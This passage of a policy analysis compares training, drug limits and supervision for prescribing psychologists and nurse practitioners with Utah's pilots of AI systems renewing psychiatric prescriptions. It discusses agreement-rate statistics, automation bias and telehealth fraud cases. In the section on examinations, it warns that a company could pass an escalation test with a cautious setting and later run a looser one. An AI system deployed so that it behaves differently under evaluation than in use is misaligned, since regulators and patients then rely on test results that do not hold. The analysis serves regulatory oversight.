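Illinois's requirements come closest to physician assistant training, and the state accepts the physician assistant examination in place of the psychologists' own. Of the five, only Illinois clearly requires more clinical variety than the military project did.

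The national model requires less training than the military program did. Its 400 classroom hours are a little over half of what the later military classes had. Its minimum of 100 patients looks closer to the roughly 160 that each of the two students in the last military class treated, but those students worked full time for a year, half of it on a psychiatric ward, and the national model requires no inpatient work. The military results are therefore good evidence that psychologists can learn to prescribe, but much weaker evidence that the current courses are long enough.

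### Why the two sides count hours differently

The American Medical Association's *Protect physician-led care* (2024) puts psychiatrists' clinical training at 12,000 to 16,000 hours and says the psychologists' prescribing course can take as little as 400 hours. Psychologists' groups prefer to compare the whole path to a licence. *Comparison of Training for Prescribing Providers*, a chart adapted from a 2022 paper by the psychologists Gavazzi and Warner, gives no hours. It lists the degrees, internships, licences and examinations each profession requires, and shows more steps for psychologists than for psychiatrists.

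| What is counted | Psychologist | Psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association's headline figures | As little as 400 (prescribing course only) | 12,000–16,000 (all clinical training) |
| All clinical hours, with or without drugs | At least 3,420 | About 10,750 |
| Classroom hours on how disease affects the body | 57 | 986 |
| Classroom hours in pharmacology | 60 | 60 |

All but the first row come from Robiner and colleagues.

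The headline comparison overstates the training gap because it sets psychologists' classroom course against the other group's entire clinical training. It leaves out psychologists' thousands of clinical hours. Counting all of those hours would understate the gap, though, since psychologists spent them on diagnosis and talking therapy and did not manage medication.

The two figures for psychiatrists differ mostly because they are based on different working weeks. Robiner and colleagues assumed 40 hours a week, but residents usually work longer. At 45 to 60 hours a week, the same number of weeks gives roughly 12,000 to 16,000 hours.

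Comparisons of training also depend on which subjects are counted. Muse and McGrath, who support prescribing by psychologists, published a comparison in 2010 that counted psychological assessment, talking therapy and research methods as relevant training. They concluded that prescribing psychologists were at least as well qualified to prescribe psychiatric drugs as physicians and psychiatric nurses. Heiby, a critic, objected that they had left out anatomy, genetics and the study of disease, along with the physicians' residencies.

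The pharmacology row is the most surprising, because the professions spend about the same classroom time on drugs. They differ in how much they study the rest of the body, and the main disagreement is over how much of that training a psychiatric prescriber needs. The American Medical Association notes that 18 of the 30 most prescribed psychiatric drugs carry the FDA's most serious warning. The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology stated in 1991 that no psychiatric drug acts only on the brain and nervous system, and it rejected "crash" courses for prescribers.

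The military project cut its basic science training by two thirds without any visible harm, though it mostly treated patients with few physical illnesses. Robiner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the minimum hours of training needed for competent prescribing.

### What an examination can show about software

States require training hours as a stand-in for things that are harder to measure. They want the prescriber to know the relevant medicine and to have practised using it on real patients, and they want a person who can be held accountable for the result. An AI system has no training hours in this sense, so a regulator has to check for each of these directly.

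Knowledge is the easiest to test. A written examination of 150 questions works for people because someone who answers them well has almost certainly studied the rest of the subject too. That inference is less safe for software, because its training data may have included the same questions, or it may answer hard questions correctly and still make a mistake that no student would. A regulator can reduce the problem by asking thousands of new, unpublished questions, more than any human candidate could sit through.

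Practised judgement is harder to test. One military graduate noticed protein in a patient's urine results, a possible sign of kidney disease. Multiple-choice tests rarely measure this skill, because the question already includes the relevant details. Simulated patients test it better. An evaluator can hide a warning sign in an otherwise routine prescription renewal, see whether the system finds it, and repeat the test hundreds of times with small variations. In that respect, software is easier to examine than a person. But a simulated case contains only what its author thought to include, and real patients bring problems that nobody anticipated.

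Utah's required review of real cases fills some of that gap and is the closest equivalent to the clinical year. But a physician who reads only the patient's answers to the AI system cannot notice a problem that never came up in the interview. The military students' supervisors worked on the same wards and knew many of the same patients, so they could see what a student had missed.

Military evaluators were most reassured that graduates knew when to ask for help. The software equivalent is escalating a case to a clinician, which regulators can test well. Utah, for example, requires that Nolla's acne system miss no hard stops. A graduate's caution was part of how that person worked, and supervisors watched it over months. An AI system's threshold for escalation, however, is a setting that the company controls, and every escalation uses the company's clinician time. The company could pass the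 test with a cautious setting and later run the system with a looser one.

An examination can't show whether a prescriber is accountable. People are accountable through their licence. A psychologist who prescribes carelessly can lose the certificate, the income and years of work, and a patient or a board knows who made the decision. Software has nothing of its own to lose, and the physician named on its prescriptions may not have made the decision. Who pays when a patient is harmed is a separate problem.

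Licensing also relies on prescribers staying about as competent as they were when they passed the examination. People change slowly and keep most of what they learned, so boards can test them once and then ask for fairly little. New Mexico and Louisiana require 20 hours of continuing education a year, and Robiner and colleagues note that prescribing psychologists never have to prove their competence again. This is already a weak safeguard for people, and it would be much weaker for software.

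Overnight, a company can replace an AI prescriber's underlying model, rewrite its instructions or change how it reads a pharmacy record, and patients will still see the same name on the screen. A change meant to improve one kind of case can make another worse. If a system earns its agreement rate over 250 renewals and the company then updates it, that rate applies only to the earlier version.

Similarly, the military project's curriculum changed so often that in 1995 the evaluators found it hard to judge whether it was adequate. They recommended ending the project unless the military dealt with this and other problems. For software, it would be sensible to authorise a specific version. The company would report each change and rerun a confidential set of test cases before release, and clinicians would go back to reviewing every prescription after a major change.

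Retesting an AI system would be far cheaper than retesting people. The military spent $1.75 million evaluating ten graduates, each of whom could treat only a limited number of patients. One evaluation of an AI system covers every copy of that version, though any fault the evaluation misses will also be in every copy.

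## Limits on drugs and patients

Besides requiring training, states that let psychologists prescribe limited which drugs they could order and, in some cases, which patients they could prescribe for. Most also gave the patient's own doctor a part in the decision. The limits reduce what a psychologist needs to know. For example, one who may not prescribe for pregnant women or people with heart disease needs to know less about either condition.

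### How four states drew the lines

Illinois is the strictest. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Written collaborative agreements*, a physician delegates prescribing authority to the psychologist and may delegate only psychiatric drugs that the physician normally prescribes. The law excludes several groups of patients:

- anyone under 17
- pregnant patients
- people with serious conditions such as heart disease, cancer, stroke or seizures
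- people with developmental or intellectual disabilities

Illinois law also rules out narcotics and all Schedule II drugs, so psychologists there cannot prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The law excludes "benzodiazepine Schedule III controlled substances" too, which is puzzling because federal law puts benzodiazepines in Schedule IV.

Until July 2026, Illinois also excluded patients over 65. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 68* required a psychologist to start moving a 65-year-old patient to a physician at least three months before the patient's 66th birthday, even if the patient was doing well. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1743* (2025) originally proposed to drop both age limits and let psychologists prescribe Schedule II drugs other than opioids. Senators narrowed the bill to removing the upper age limit, then passed it 52 to 1. Illinois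 kept every other exclusion, twelve years after it first let psychologists prescribe.

New Mexico's limits are much looser. The New Mexico Legislature's *SB 9* lets psychologists prescribe any drug whose main approved use is treating a mental disorder, or that standard reference books list as psychotherapeutic, including controlled substances. Its prescribing provisions set no age limit and do not exclude patients who are pregnant or physically ill. Instead, psychologists must keep up a working relationship with the clinician who looks after the patient's general health, and they cannot prescribe for a patient who refuses to let the two share information.

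Psychologists in New Mexico once had to contact the clinician before prescribing, and had to defer if the clinician thought the patient's medical condition ruled the drug out. The New Mexico Register's *Conditional Prescription Certificate or Prescription Certificate Health Care Practitioner Collaboration Guidelines* (2022) replaced this with written notice within 24 hours of the prescription, by which time the patient may already have taken the first tablet.

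Louisiana still gives primary care providers a veto over prescriptions by most of its prescribing psychologists, whom it calls medical psychologists. The Louisiana Legislature's *Consultation and collaboration for medical psychologists without a certificate of advanced practice* requires the patient's primary care provider to agree to the treatment, and these psychologists cannot prescribe to a patient who has no such provider. Psychologists with the advanced certificate only have to send the provider a treatment plan at the start, follow-up reports as needed and a summary at least once a year. In 2024 the state began allowing nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as well as physicians, to give the required agreement. Medical psychologists may prescribe drugs customarily used for mental disorders, but not opioid painkillers.

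Iowa's statute allows guidelines to restrict prescribing for much the same groups that Illinois excludes outright, according to the Iowa Legislature. Psychologists who specialise in children or elderly people must first spend at least a year prescribing for them under supervision. Iowa's joint rules limit prescribing psychologists to drugs that the FDA has explicitly approved for a mental disorder. This excludes propranolol, a heart drug that many doctors prescribe for stage fright.

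States mostly restricted which controlled substances nurse practitioners could prescribe, rather than which patients they could treat. Florida barred them from prescribing any controlled substance until 2017. It then limited Schedule II prescriptions to seven days, except for psychiatric drugs prescribed by psychiatric nurses, and let only those nurses prescribe controlled psychiatric drugs to children. Texas has let nurse practitioners order Schedule II drugs only in hospitals and hospices. Federal law barred nurse practitioners from prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, from an office until 2016, and since 2023 it has required no special permission.

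Software could follow some of these limits more reliably than people do. A program can apply a drug list or an age limit to every request if its data are right. Iowa's rule that psychologists prescribe only where their training is adequate is harder to apply to software, because it depends on prescribers recognising what they do not know. A software company could give New Mexico's 24-hour notice at almost no cost. Yet David Nau, a pharmacy professor, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the patient's usual prescriber would not know about a Doctronic renewal without searching for it.

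### Why the drug matters so much in psychiatry

Lithium is the clearest case for a drug limit. Treatment aims for a blood level of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and poisoning usually becomes a concern at about 1.5. The kidneys clear lithium from the body, but dehydration, ibuprofen and several common blood pressure drugs make them retain it. A patient whose dose has not changed for years can therefore develop tremor, confusion and, in severe cases, seizures. Patients need a blood test about 12 hours after the last dose, repeated every few months, along with kidney and thyroid tests.

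Clozapine, an antipsychotic for schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped, can stop the body from making enough neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. This happens to just under 1 in 100 patients, who may feel nothing until they have a serious infection. Clinicians check neutrophil counts every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme that tied dispensing to these results, but the drug's label still calls for the tests.

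Clozapine also shows that renewing a drug at the same dose is not always safe. A patient who has missed two days or more must restart at a very small dose and build up again, because the old dose could cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure or a seizure.

The main worry with antidepressants is often a wrong diagnosis. Bipolar disorder frequently begins with depression, and the patient may not have had a manic episode yet, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. An antidepressant given without a mood stabiliser can trigger mania in some of these patients. How often this happens is disputed, and the risk seems higher with older tricyclic drugs than with SSRIs. Before starting treatment, a clinician should ask about past periods of unusual energy and any family history of bipolar disorder.

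A drug's risks also depend on the patient's age. In the trials that the FDA pooled, antidepressants led to about 14 extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients under 18 and 5 extra per 1,000 among those aged 18 to 24, but 6 fewer per 1,000 among those over 65. The danger is greatest in the first few months and after a change of dose, so the safeguard is to stay in close contact with the patient at those times.

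An unchanged prescription can become unsafe when the patient starts another drug or gets older. Paroxetine can block the body from activating tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. SSRIs increase the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the maximum daily dose on its label drops from 40 to 20 milligrams after the age of 60. A system can catch all of these problems if it has the patient's age and a complete list of medicines. Pharmacy records are a better source for that list than patients, who may forget some.

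### What Legion's system may renew

The thirteen drugs that TechRepublic lists from Legion's agreement fall into four groups:

- SSRIs: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram and paroxetine
- related antidepressants that also act on noradrenaline: venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine and duloxetine
- other antidepressants: bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine
- drugs for anxiety: buspirone and hydroxyzine

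The agreement excludes lithium, clozapine and other drugs that need regular tests, so it avoids most of the hazards a questionnaire is worst at finding. Some remain. For example, venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, and bupropion is unsafe for anyone who has developed seizures or an eating disorder. Nau, discussing a blood pressure drug, notes that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure and Doctronic's system cannot. The same objection applies to venlafaxine.

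Legion also requires patients to be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. If the company applies the psychiatrist requirement literally, it will exclude the many people who get their antidepressants from a family doctor or nurse practitioner. That would also weaken Utah's argument for the pilot, because the shortage of psychiatrists most hurts people who don't have one.

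In addition to these limits, conditions such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy automatically stop the process and send the case to a clinician. The table compares Legion's rules with those for psychologists in three states.

| | Illinois psychologists | Louisiana psychologists | New Mexico psychologists | Legion's AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a drug or change a dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
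| Stimulants | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lithium and antipsychotics | Yes, if the physician delegates them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pregnant patients | No | Yes, if the primary care provider agrees | Yes | Passes to a clinician |
| Patients with heart disease | No | Yes, if the primary care provider agrees | Yes | Not a listed stop |
| Patient's regular clinician | Separate collaborating physician reviews orders monthly | Must agree first, unless the psychologist has the advanced certificate | Gets written notice within 24 hours | No role in the state's summary |

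Legion's drug list is far narrower than any psychologist's. Its limits on treating physically ill patients are looser than those for psychologists in Illinois, but this is easier to defend because the drugs are mild and the doses don't change.

### Is renewing a drug safer than starting one?

Utah's renewal pilots all assume that renewing a prescription is safer than starting one, and there are good reasons to think so. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, the patient has tolerated it, and with antidepressants the riskiest months have usually passed. An error in a renewal also tends to continue an existing treatment, whereas an error in a first prescription exposes someone to a new one.

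Critics reply that a renewal is often the only time anyone asks whether the treatment still makes sense. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist who advises Drug Topics, argues that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after sudden events in a patient's life and doubts that a bot could account for this. The American Psychiatric Association similarly says that automated systems may have difficulty interpreting subtle changes in behaviour, side effects and circumstances. A patient could also stay on a drug for years after they stop needing it, because each renewal looked fine on its own.

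Both sides have a point, but the distinction between starting and renewing a drug is too crude to be the only basis for a safety rule. Utah now lets Nolla's system start patients on an acne cream, which is less dangerous than renewing lithium without a blood test. Risk also depends on the drug, the time since the last dose change and the time since a clinician last spoke to the patient. Utah addresses the last of these by limiting how many times Doctronic can renew a drug before the patient sees a clinician.

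### A patient who feels excellent

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has taken 100 milligrams of sertraline a day for 14 months. She asks for a renewal and reports that she is sleeping about four hours a night and feels better than she has in years.

She may have recovered and be busy with a new job, or she may be hypomanic, which would suggest that her depression was part of bipolar disorder. Psychiatrists diagnose hypomania when a clearly raised or irritable mood and unusual energy last at least four days, together with several other signs, such as sleeping much less without feeling tired.

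A basic renewal questionnaire would probably lead to approval, because she says the drug is working and has no side effects. The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, does little better. It scores nine symptoms over the past two weeks, and its sleep item covers trouble sleeping or sleeping too much. Neither applies to her, because she can sleep but doesn't want to. Her total would be close to zero, which looks like an excellent response to treatment.

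A questionnaire designed to look for mania would do much better. It would ask whether she needs less sleep than usual and still feels rested, whether her thoughts are racing, whether she is spending more or taking unusual risks, and whether other people have commented. Legion's rules count hypomania as a stop, so her answer about sleep should be enough to send the case to a clinician. Software has an advantage because it can ask every patient these questions at every renewal and compare the answers with last time, which makes a drop from seven hours of sleep to four easy to detect.

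The system has only her answers, so it could still miss her if she had answered differently. She might say her sleep is fine, or play down the problem because she has learned that some answers delay the prescription. A psychiatrist talking to her might notice that she speaks fast and jumps between subjects, or that this is unlike her. With her permission, the psychiatrist could also call her husband, who might mention the two cars she bought last week.

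The system could also escalate too many patients. If it refers every patient who sleeps badly or has a very good week to a clinician, it will send large numbers of healthy people, and clinicians who see mostly false alarms may start to skim the referrals.

### What a refusal can do

Stopping the renewal does not by itself make her safe. If she has two weeks of tablets left, a clinician has time to talk to her and may decide to taper the sertraline and start a mood stabiliser. If she took her last tablet yesterday, she is already off sertraline before a clinician has decided whether she should stop.

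Patients often run out this way, and Nau expects that many will learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea, anxiety, poor sleep and sensations like small electric shocks. With paroxetine and venlafaxine, which leave the body quickly, symptoms can begin within a day or two. Fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks, so a gap in doses matters much less. How much a weekend's wait affects a patient on Legion's list therefore depends on the drug, and can range from a minor nuisance to a few miserable days.

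Relapse is the more serious risk if the gap becomes permanent. ANTLER, a British trial published in 2021, followed 478 general practice patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Within a year, 56 per cent of those who tapered off had relapsed, compared with 39 per cent of those who continued. All four drugs in the trial are on Legion's list. The patients came off gradually and on purpose, so the trial is weak evidence about missing a few days, but it does show what can happen to people who stop taking their drug for good after a refusal.

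A cautious system should ask how many tablets the patient has left and treat an empty bottle as urgent. In most cases it escalates to a clinician, the clinician could approve a week's supply the same day and decide on the longer renewal later. Possible mania is an exception because the patient may need to stop the antidepressant, so someone needs to speak to them before deciding.

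## Supervision, and when it was lifted

Limits on drugs and patients reduce the number of mistakes a new prescriber can make, and supervision is supposed to catch some of the rest. In most states that let psychologists prescribe, and many that let nurse practitioners do so, supervision is temporary. A physician oversees the new prescriber for a set period and steps back after somebody confirms that it went well. Utah's agreements follow the same pattern for software, but they base the length of supervision on the number of cases, while the states mostly base it on time.

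### Conditional certificates for psychologists

A psychologist in New Mexico who has finished the training and passed the examination first receives a two-year conditional certificate, which allows prescribing only under a physician's supervision. To get the full certificate, the psychologist must have the supervising physician certify those two years and pass an independent peer review by other clinicians. Iowa, Idaho and Colorado have similar two-year stages.

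Louisiana's certificate of advanced practice, which ends the primary care provider's veto, requires:

- three years of practice as a medical psychologist
- at least 100 patients treated, including 25 on major psychotropic drugs and 25 on major antidepressants
- recommendations from two physicians who have collaborated with them
- 100 hours of further education in psychiatric drugs

A hundred patients in three years is about three new patients a month, so few applicants would fall short of that requirement. The recommendations matter more, because they come from physicians who have seen how the psychologist handles difficult cases. The applicant chooses those physicians, though, so New Mexico's peer review is a useful check on favouritism. In Illinois, psychologists need a collaborating physician for as long as they prescribe.

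### Collaborative agreements for nurse practitioners

Early in 2025, the American Association of Nurse Practitioners counted 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, with full practice authority. Wisconsin became the 28th when its governor signed a law that August. Washington and Oregon give nurse practitioners this authority as soon as they are licensed. Other states, including some that the association does not count, require them to work with a physician first.

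| State | What a nurse practitioner must complete first |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 3,840 hours of practice with a physician |
| Illinois | 4,000 hours, plus 250 hours of further education |
| Virginia | Three years of full-time practice |
| California | Three years or 4,600 hours to work without physician protocols in a group setting, then three more years to practise alone |

Illinois requires nurse practitioners to have a consulting arrangement with a physician before they prescribe benzodiazepines, even after supervision ends. Utah's decision to release Doctronic from supervision one drug group at a time follows similar reasoning.

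The hours rarely have to be in psychiatry. A nurse who spent 4,000 hours treating diabetes and blood pressure may then prescribe antidepressants without supervision. *The Global Landscape of Neuropsychiatric Prescribing Practices of Nurses* (Naidoo, Filmalter and Cordier, 2025) describes an older survey of 42 American nurse practitioners who worked outside psychiatry. About 60 per cent prescribed antidepressants, half received three hours or less a year of continuing education on psychiatric drugs, and two thirds said they needed more. The sample was very small and not random, but it suggests that a nurse can have many hours of practice and little psychiatric experience.

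Where a collaborative agreement applies, state rules often set how much of a nurse practitioner's work the physician must check. Tennessee has required physicians to review 20 per cent of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days and to visit remote clinics at least once in the same period. Missouri has required a review of 10 per cent of charts every two weeks, and 20 per cent of those in which the nurse prescribed a controlled substance. Other states let the physician and nurse practitioner decide the amount.

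A chart quota guarantees little except that someone reads some records. The physician sees only what the nurse wrote down, usually after the patient has started the drug. If the nurse never asked about mania, the chart won't mention it, and the visit will look fine to the physician.

Many physicians also charge for supervision. Martin and Alexander, of the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, surveyed nurses with advanced training nationwide and reported in 2019 that fees often exceeded $6,000 a year and ran as high as $50,000. Nurses in rural areas and in nurse-run clinics were more likely to pay. Online brokers now match nurses with physicians for a monthly fee, and the nurse and physician may never work in the same building.

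A fee gives the supervising physician a reason to keep the arrangement going, and a physician who objects too often may lose the clinician who pays it. Charging a fee is not evidence of bad supervision, since reading charts takes time and the physician accepts some legal risk. States could require supervisors to report how many charts they questioned, which would show more about the supervision than a signed agreement does.

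### Cerebral and Done

Two telehealth companies show that a licence and a supervisor can provide little protection when a business controls how clinicians work. Both grew quickly after the federal government let clinicians prescribe controlled substances without an in-person visit during the pandemic.

Cerebral sold subscriptions for online mental health care and relied heavily on nurse practitioners, who held ordinary state licences and in many states needed a physician's collaboration. Federal prosecutors found that the company's business practices encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants improperly. A former executive had alleged in a 2022 lawsuit that managers wanted to prescribe stimulants to every patient with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, because those patients stayed subscribed. Cerebral stopped prescribing controlled substances that year. In November 2024 it agreed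 to pay about $3.65 million, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it.

Prosecutors said Done arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills and took in over $100 million. The company kept first appointments under 30 minutes and told clinicians to prescribe even to people who did not qualify. It paid clinicians by the number of patients who received prescriptions and paid nothing for follow-up visits. Patients could set refill requests to go out automatically each month. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the founder, Ruthia He, and the clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute stimulants illegally and to commit health care fraud. Distributing stimulants illegally carries up to 20 years in prison.

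Brody is a psychiatrist, the kind of person supervision rules put in charge, but that made no difference because the company decided how much time clinicians had, what they saw and what they were paid for. A state board that checked only the licences and agreements would probably have found them in order.

Utah's ban on controlled substances removes the strongest of these temptations, as few people will pay a subscription to get sertraline they don't need. But Doctronic charges only $4 for a renewal, which would buy 96 seconds of a physician's time at $150 an hour, before the company has paid for anything else. Careful review therefore loses money on each renewal, which gives the company a strong financial reason to get through the reviewed stages quickly.

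The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. A contract seems unlikely to fully achieve this while the company pays the clinicians who handle escalations. Doctronic's own physicians also did the reviews in its first stage, although the state has since started an independent review.

### The arithmetic of review and release

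Officials have considered longer-term models for AI that are taken directly from the supervision of human clinicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists "collaborative practice", in which a physician oversees the AI, and a licence that would follow FDA-evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency". For now, Utah uses staged review. Legion's agreement sets the clearest limits, allowing at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests (over 98 per cent agreement) and nine in the next 1,000 (over 99 per cent).

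Whether a system passes depends partly on luck, because 250 requests are only a sample of those it will handle. The table gives the chance of passing each stage for systems with different true rates of agreement. The true rate is the one reviewers would find if they checked an unlimited number of similar cases.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
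|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 97% | 13% | Practically none |

A system with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent, which is below the standard, would pass the first stage about one time in eight. The second stage is much harder and would almost certainly stop it, but by then its prescriptions are going straight to the pharmacy. The system would typically reach its tenth disagreement after about 330 of these renewals, and someone would have to count disagreements as the reviews came in to notice it then.

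Utah's AI office says that a system that misses a benchmark does not advance. This is a weaker response than returning the system to review before release, as a supervisor would with a trainee who kept making mistakes. Utah does require a return to review before release for Nolla's acne system after a severe adverse event.

Rare errors are a much bigger problem. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 renewals, on average, the system makes a dangerous mistake, such as approving a drug for someone who has become manic. The chance that it makes no such mistake in 250 cases is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Over all 1,250 reviewed cases, the chance is still about 29 per cent. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, assuming they recognised every such mistake.

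Like the military graduates' clean record, a perfect result would not show that the error rate is zero. If reviewers find no errors in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 errors. Finding no errors in all 1,250 cases would lower the upper bound to about 0.24 per cent, or 240 errors a year.

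A physician who supervises a psychologist through 100 patients also can't count on seeing a mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases. But that psychologist will go on to treat perhaps a few hundred patients a year, and the next one will have different weaknesses. Every copy of an AI system has the same weaknesses, so it makes sense to require many more reviewed cases for software than for a person.

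The reviewed cases also go by much faster. New Mexico's two years are long enough for a patient to relapse, gain weight, become pregnant or stop taking the drug, and for the supervisor to hear about it. A busy AI service could get through 250 renewals in a week, when patients would have barely started a 90-day supply and reviewers wouldn't yet know how any of them did. A minimum period for each stage would fix this fairly easily. For example, the state could count a stage as complete only after 90 days have passed since the last reviewed renewal and each patient has been asked a follow-up question.

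### What an agreement rate measures

An agreement rate measures how closely the system matches its reviewers, not whether patients benefit. For example, a 62-year-old may have taken 40 milligrams of citalopram for years, twice the labeled maximum for that age. If the AI system renews the prescription and a physician who has seen that dose many times approves the renewal, the case counts as agreement even though both are wrong. If the system refuses and the physician overrules it, the disagreement counts against the system even though refusing was correct.

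According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because no system can be expected to match reviewers who disagree among themselves, but it cannot show whether the clinicians' shared habits are good. In its letter against the pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients can stay on outdated treatment when nobody reassesses it. A system that copied physicians who renew prescriptions without reassessing them would have this fault and still score very high on agreement.

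Most renewal requests from stable patients deserve approval, which inflates the agreement score further. If physicians would approve 99 requests in every 100, a program that approved everything without reading it would agree with them 99 per cent of the time and pass Legion's first stage about nine times in ten. The mistakes that matter are all in the remaining 1 per cent, so it is more informative to measure how often the system caught the cases that physicians would have refused. A single overall rate hides this. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does require separate agreement rates for approvals and denials.

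The agreement rate also depends on whose agreement counts. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew. The figure rises to 97 per cent if agreement by either the first or a second reviewer is enough, as Fierce Healthcare reported. Neither figure would meet Legion's standard of more than 98 per cent, but the way a company counts could easily change the rate by a few points and decide whether a system passes. When the physicians did not agree, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Those requests are probably more useful to a regulator than the percentage, because they show what the system failed to ask for.

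Utah considers more than the percentage. It has Doctronic analyse each disagreement and score how much harm it could have caused, so a missed drug interaction counts for more than a dispute over paperwork. But the scoring covers only disagreements, so it misses any error the physician approved.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, told the medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe for independent use. It asked for evaluations that check whether the system misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. These evaluations need an independent judgement of the right answer. For example, specialists could fully examine a sample of patients, using the chart and a conversation, and compare their conclusions with the system's and the reviewer's.

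### Do reviewers really check?

When the medical board asked for the pilot's suspension, officials replied that it was already operating safely because a physician reviews every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer if the physicians would notice a bad recommendation. The main reason to doubt that they would is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

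In an experiment published in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken about 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate mistakes in three cases. The doctors with the flawed advice scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the rest. Training did not protect them from the flawed advice, but because every doctor had AI advice, part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

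Rosbach and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects better. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue image was tumour, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct answer because of a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

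The closest evidence on prescribing is a 2017 simulation by Lyell and colleagues, in which medical students used an electronic prescribing system that warned them about dangerous orders. When the software failed to give a warning, the students missed more errors than when they had no software. A reviewer checking a renewal that the AI system has marked as appropriate is in a similar position, because they see no warning and have little reason to look for a problem.

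None of these experiments involved renewing a prescription, and experienced physicians may do better at a familiar task. But even moderate automation bias would badly distort Utah's test. If a system is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and reviewers catch every error, it has about a 3 per cent chance of passing the review of Legion's first 250 cases. If they catch only half the errors, they record disagreement in 2 per cent of cases, and the system's chance of passing rises to 44 per cent. Less careful review therefore makes the state likely to let the system work without physicians sooner.

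The simplest remedy is to have physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Doctronic's agreement has physicians review the system's decisions but does not require them to decide first. This would take longer, but it would be needed only in the reviewed stages, when the agreement rate has to be informative.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower version for cases that the system escalates. If the system has seen too few similar patients to make a reliable recommendation, the clinician's screen would show none. This depends on the system recognising unfamiliar cases, and the paper notes that language models tend to be overconfident.

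Regulators could also test the reviewing physicians by adding invented requests with a known danger to the queue, such as one for a patient on venlafaxine with very high blood pressure, and counting how many they stop. If the physicians stop 60 per cent, the state can assume that they are also missing a good share of the real errors, and adjust the agreement rate before it releases the system. Regulators could give collaborating physicians the same test using a nurse practitioner's charts, which would quickly identify any who sign everything.

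## What happened to patients

Agreement rates don't measure how patients fare after the prescription. Studies of psychologists, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, mostly using insurance claims and death records, have found no large rise in harm. How reassuring that is depends on which patients each kind of prescriber saw.

Patients choose their prescribers, and prescribers refer some patients elsewhere. A psychologist who sends everyone with heart disease to a physician will see few heart problems, even if the psychologist prescribes badly. Assigning patients to prescribers at random would solve this, but nobody has done it for prescribing psychologists. Researchers have instead adjusted for observed differences between patients, compared whole states before and after a law changed, or looked for places where chance decides who treats a patient.

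### How few psychologists prescribe

State law allowed 226 psychologists to prescribe in March 2024, according to the boards of the six states that licensed them at the time. *The Workforce of Prescribing Psychologists* (Robiner and Tompkins, 2024) compares that number with federal estimates of the physicians, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses in the same states.

| State (year of law) | Psychologists who could prescribe | Other prescribers |
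|---|---|---|
| Louisiana (2004) | 116 | 11,050 |
| New Mexico (2002) | 73 | 6,070 |
| Illinois (2014) | 20 | 46,790 |
| Idaho (2017) | 10 | 5,131 |
| Iowa (2016) | 4 | 9,230 |
| Colorado (2023) | 3 | 18,320 |
| Total | 226 | 96,591 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the last column includes surgeons and others who rarely prescribe psychiatric drugs. Psychiatric nurses are a better comparison. The number of advanced practice psychiatric nurses in the country rose from about 17,000 in 1996 to about 39,000 now, while the number of prescribing psychologists grew by about a dozen a year in the decade to 2024. The 226 prescribing psychologists include 18 who held only conditional or provisional certificates.

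Most psychologists don't seem to want to prescribe. In a 2007 survey, 14 per cent of Illinois psychologists said they would definitely train to do it. Ten years after the state passed its prescribing law, 20 of its 5,773 psychologists could prescribe. In Oregon, where legislators were considering a prescribing bill, fewer than 7 per cent were interested.

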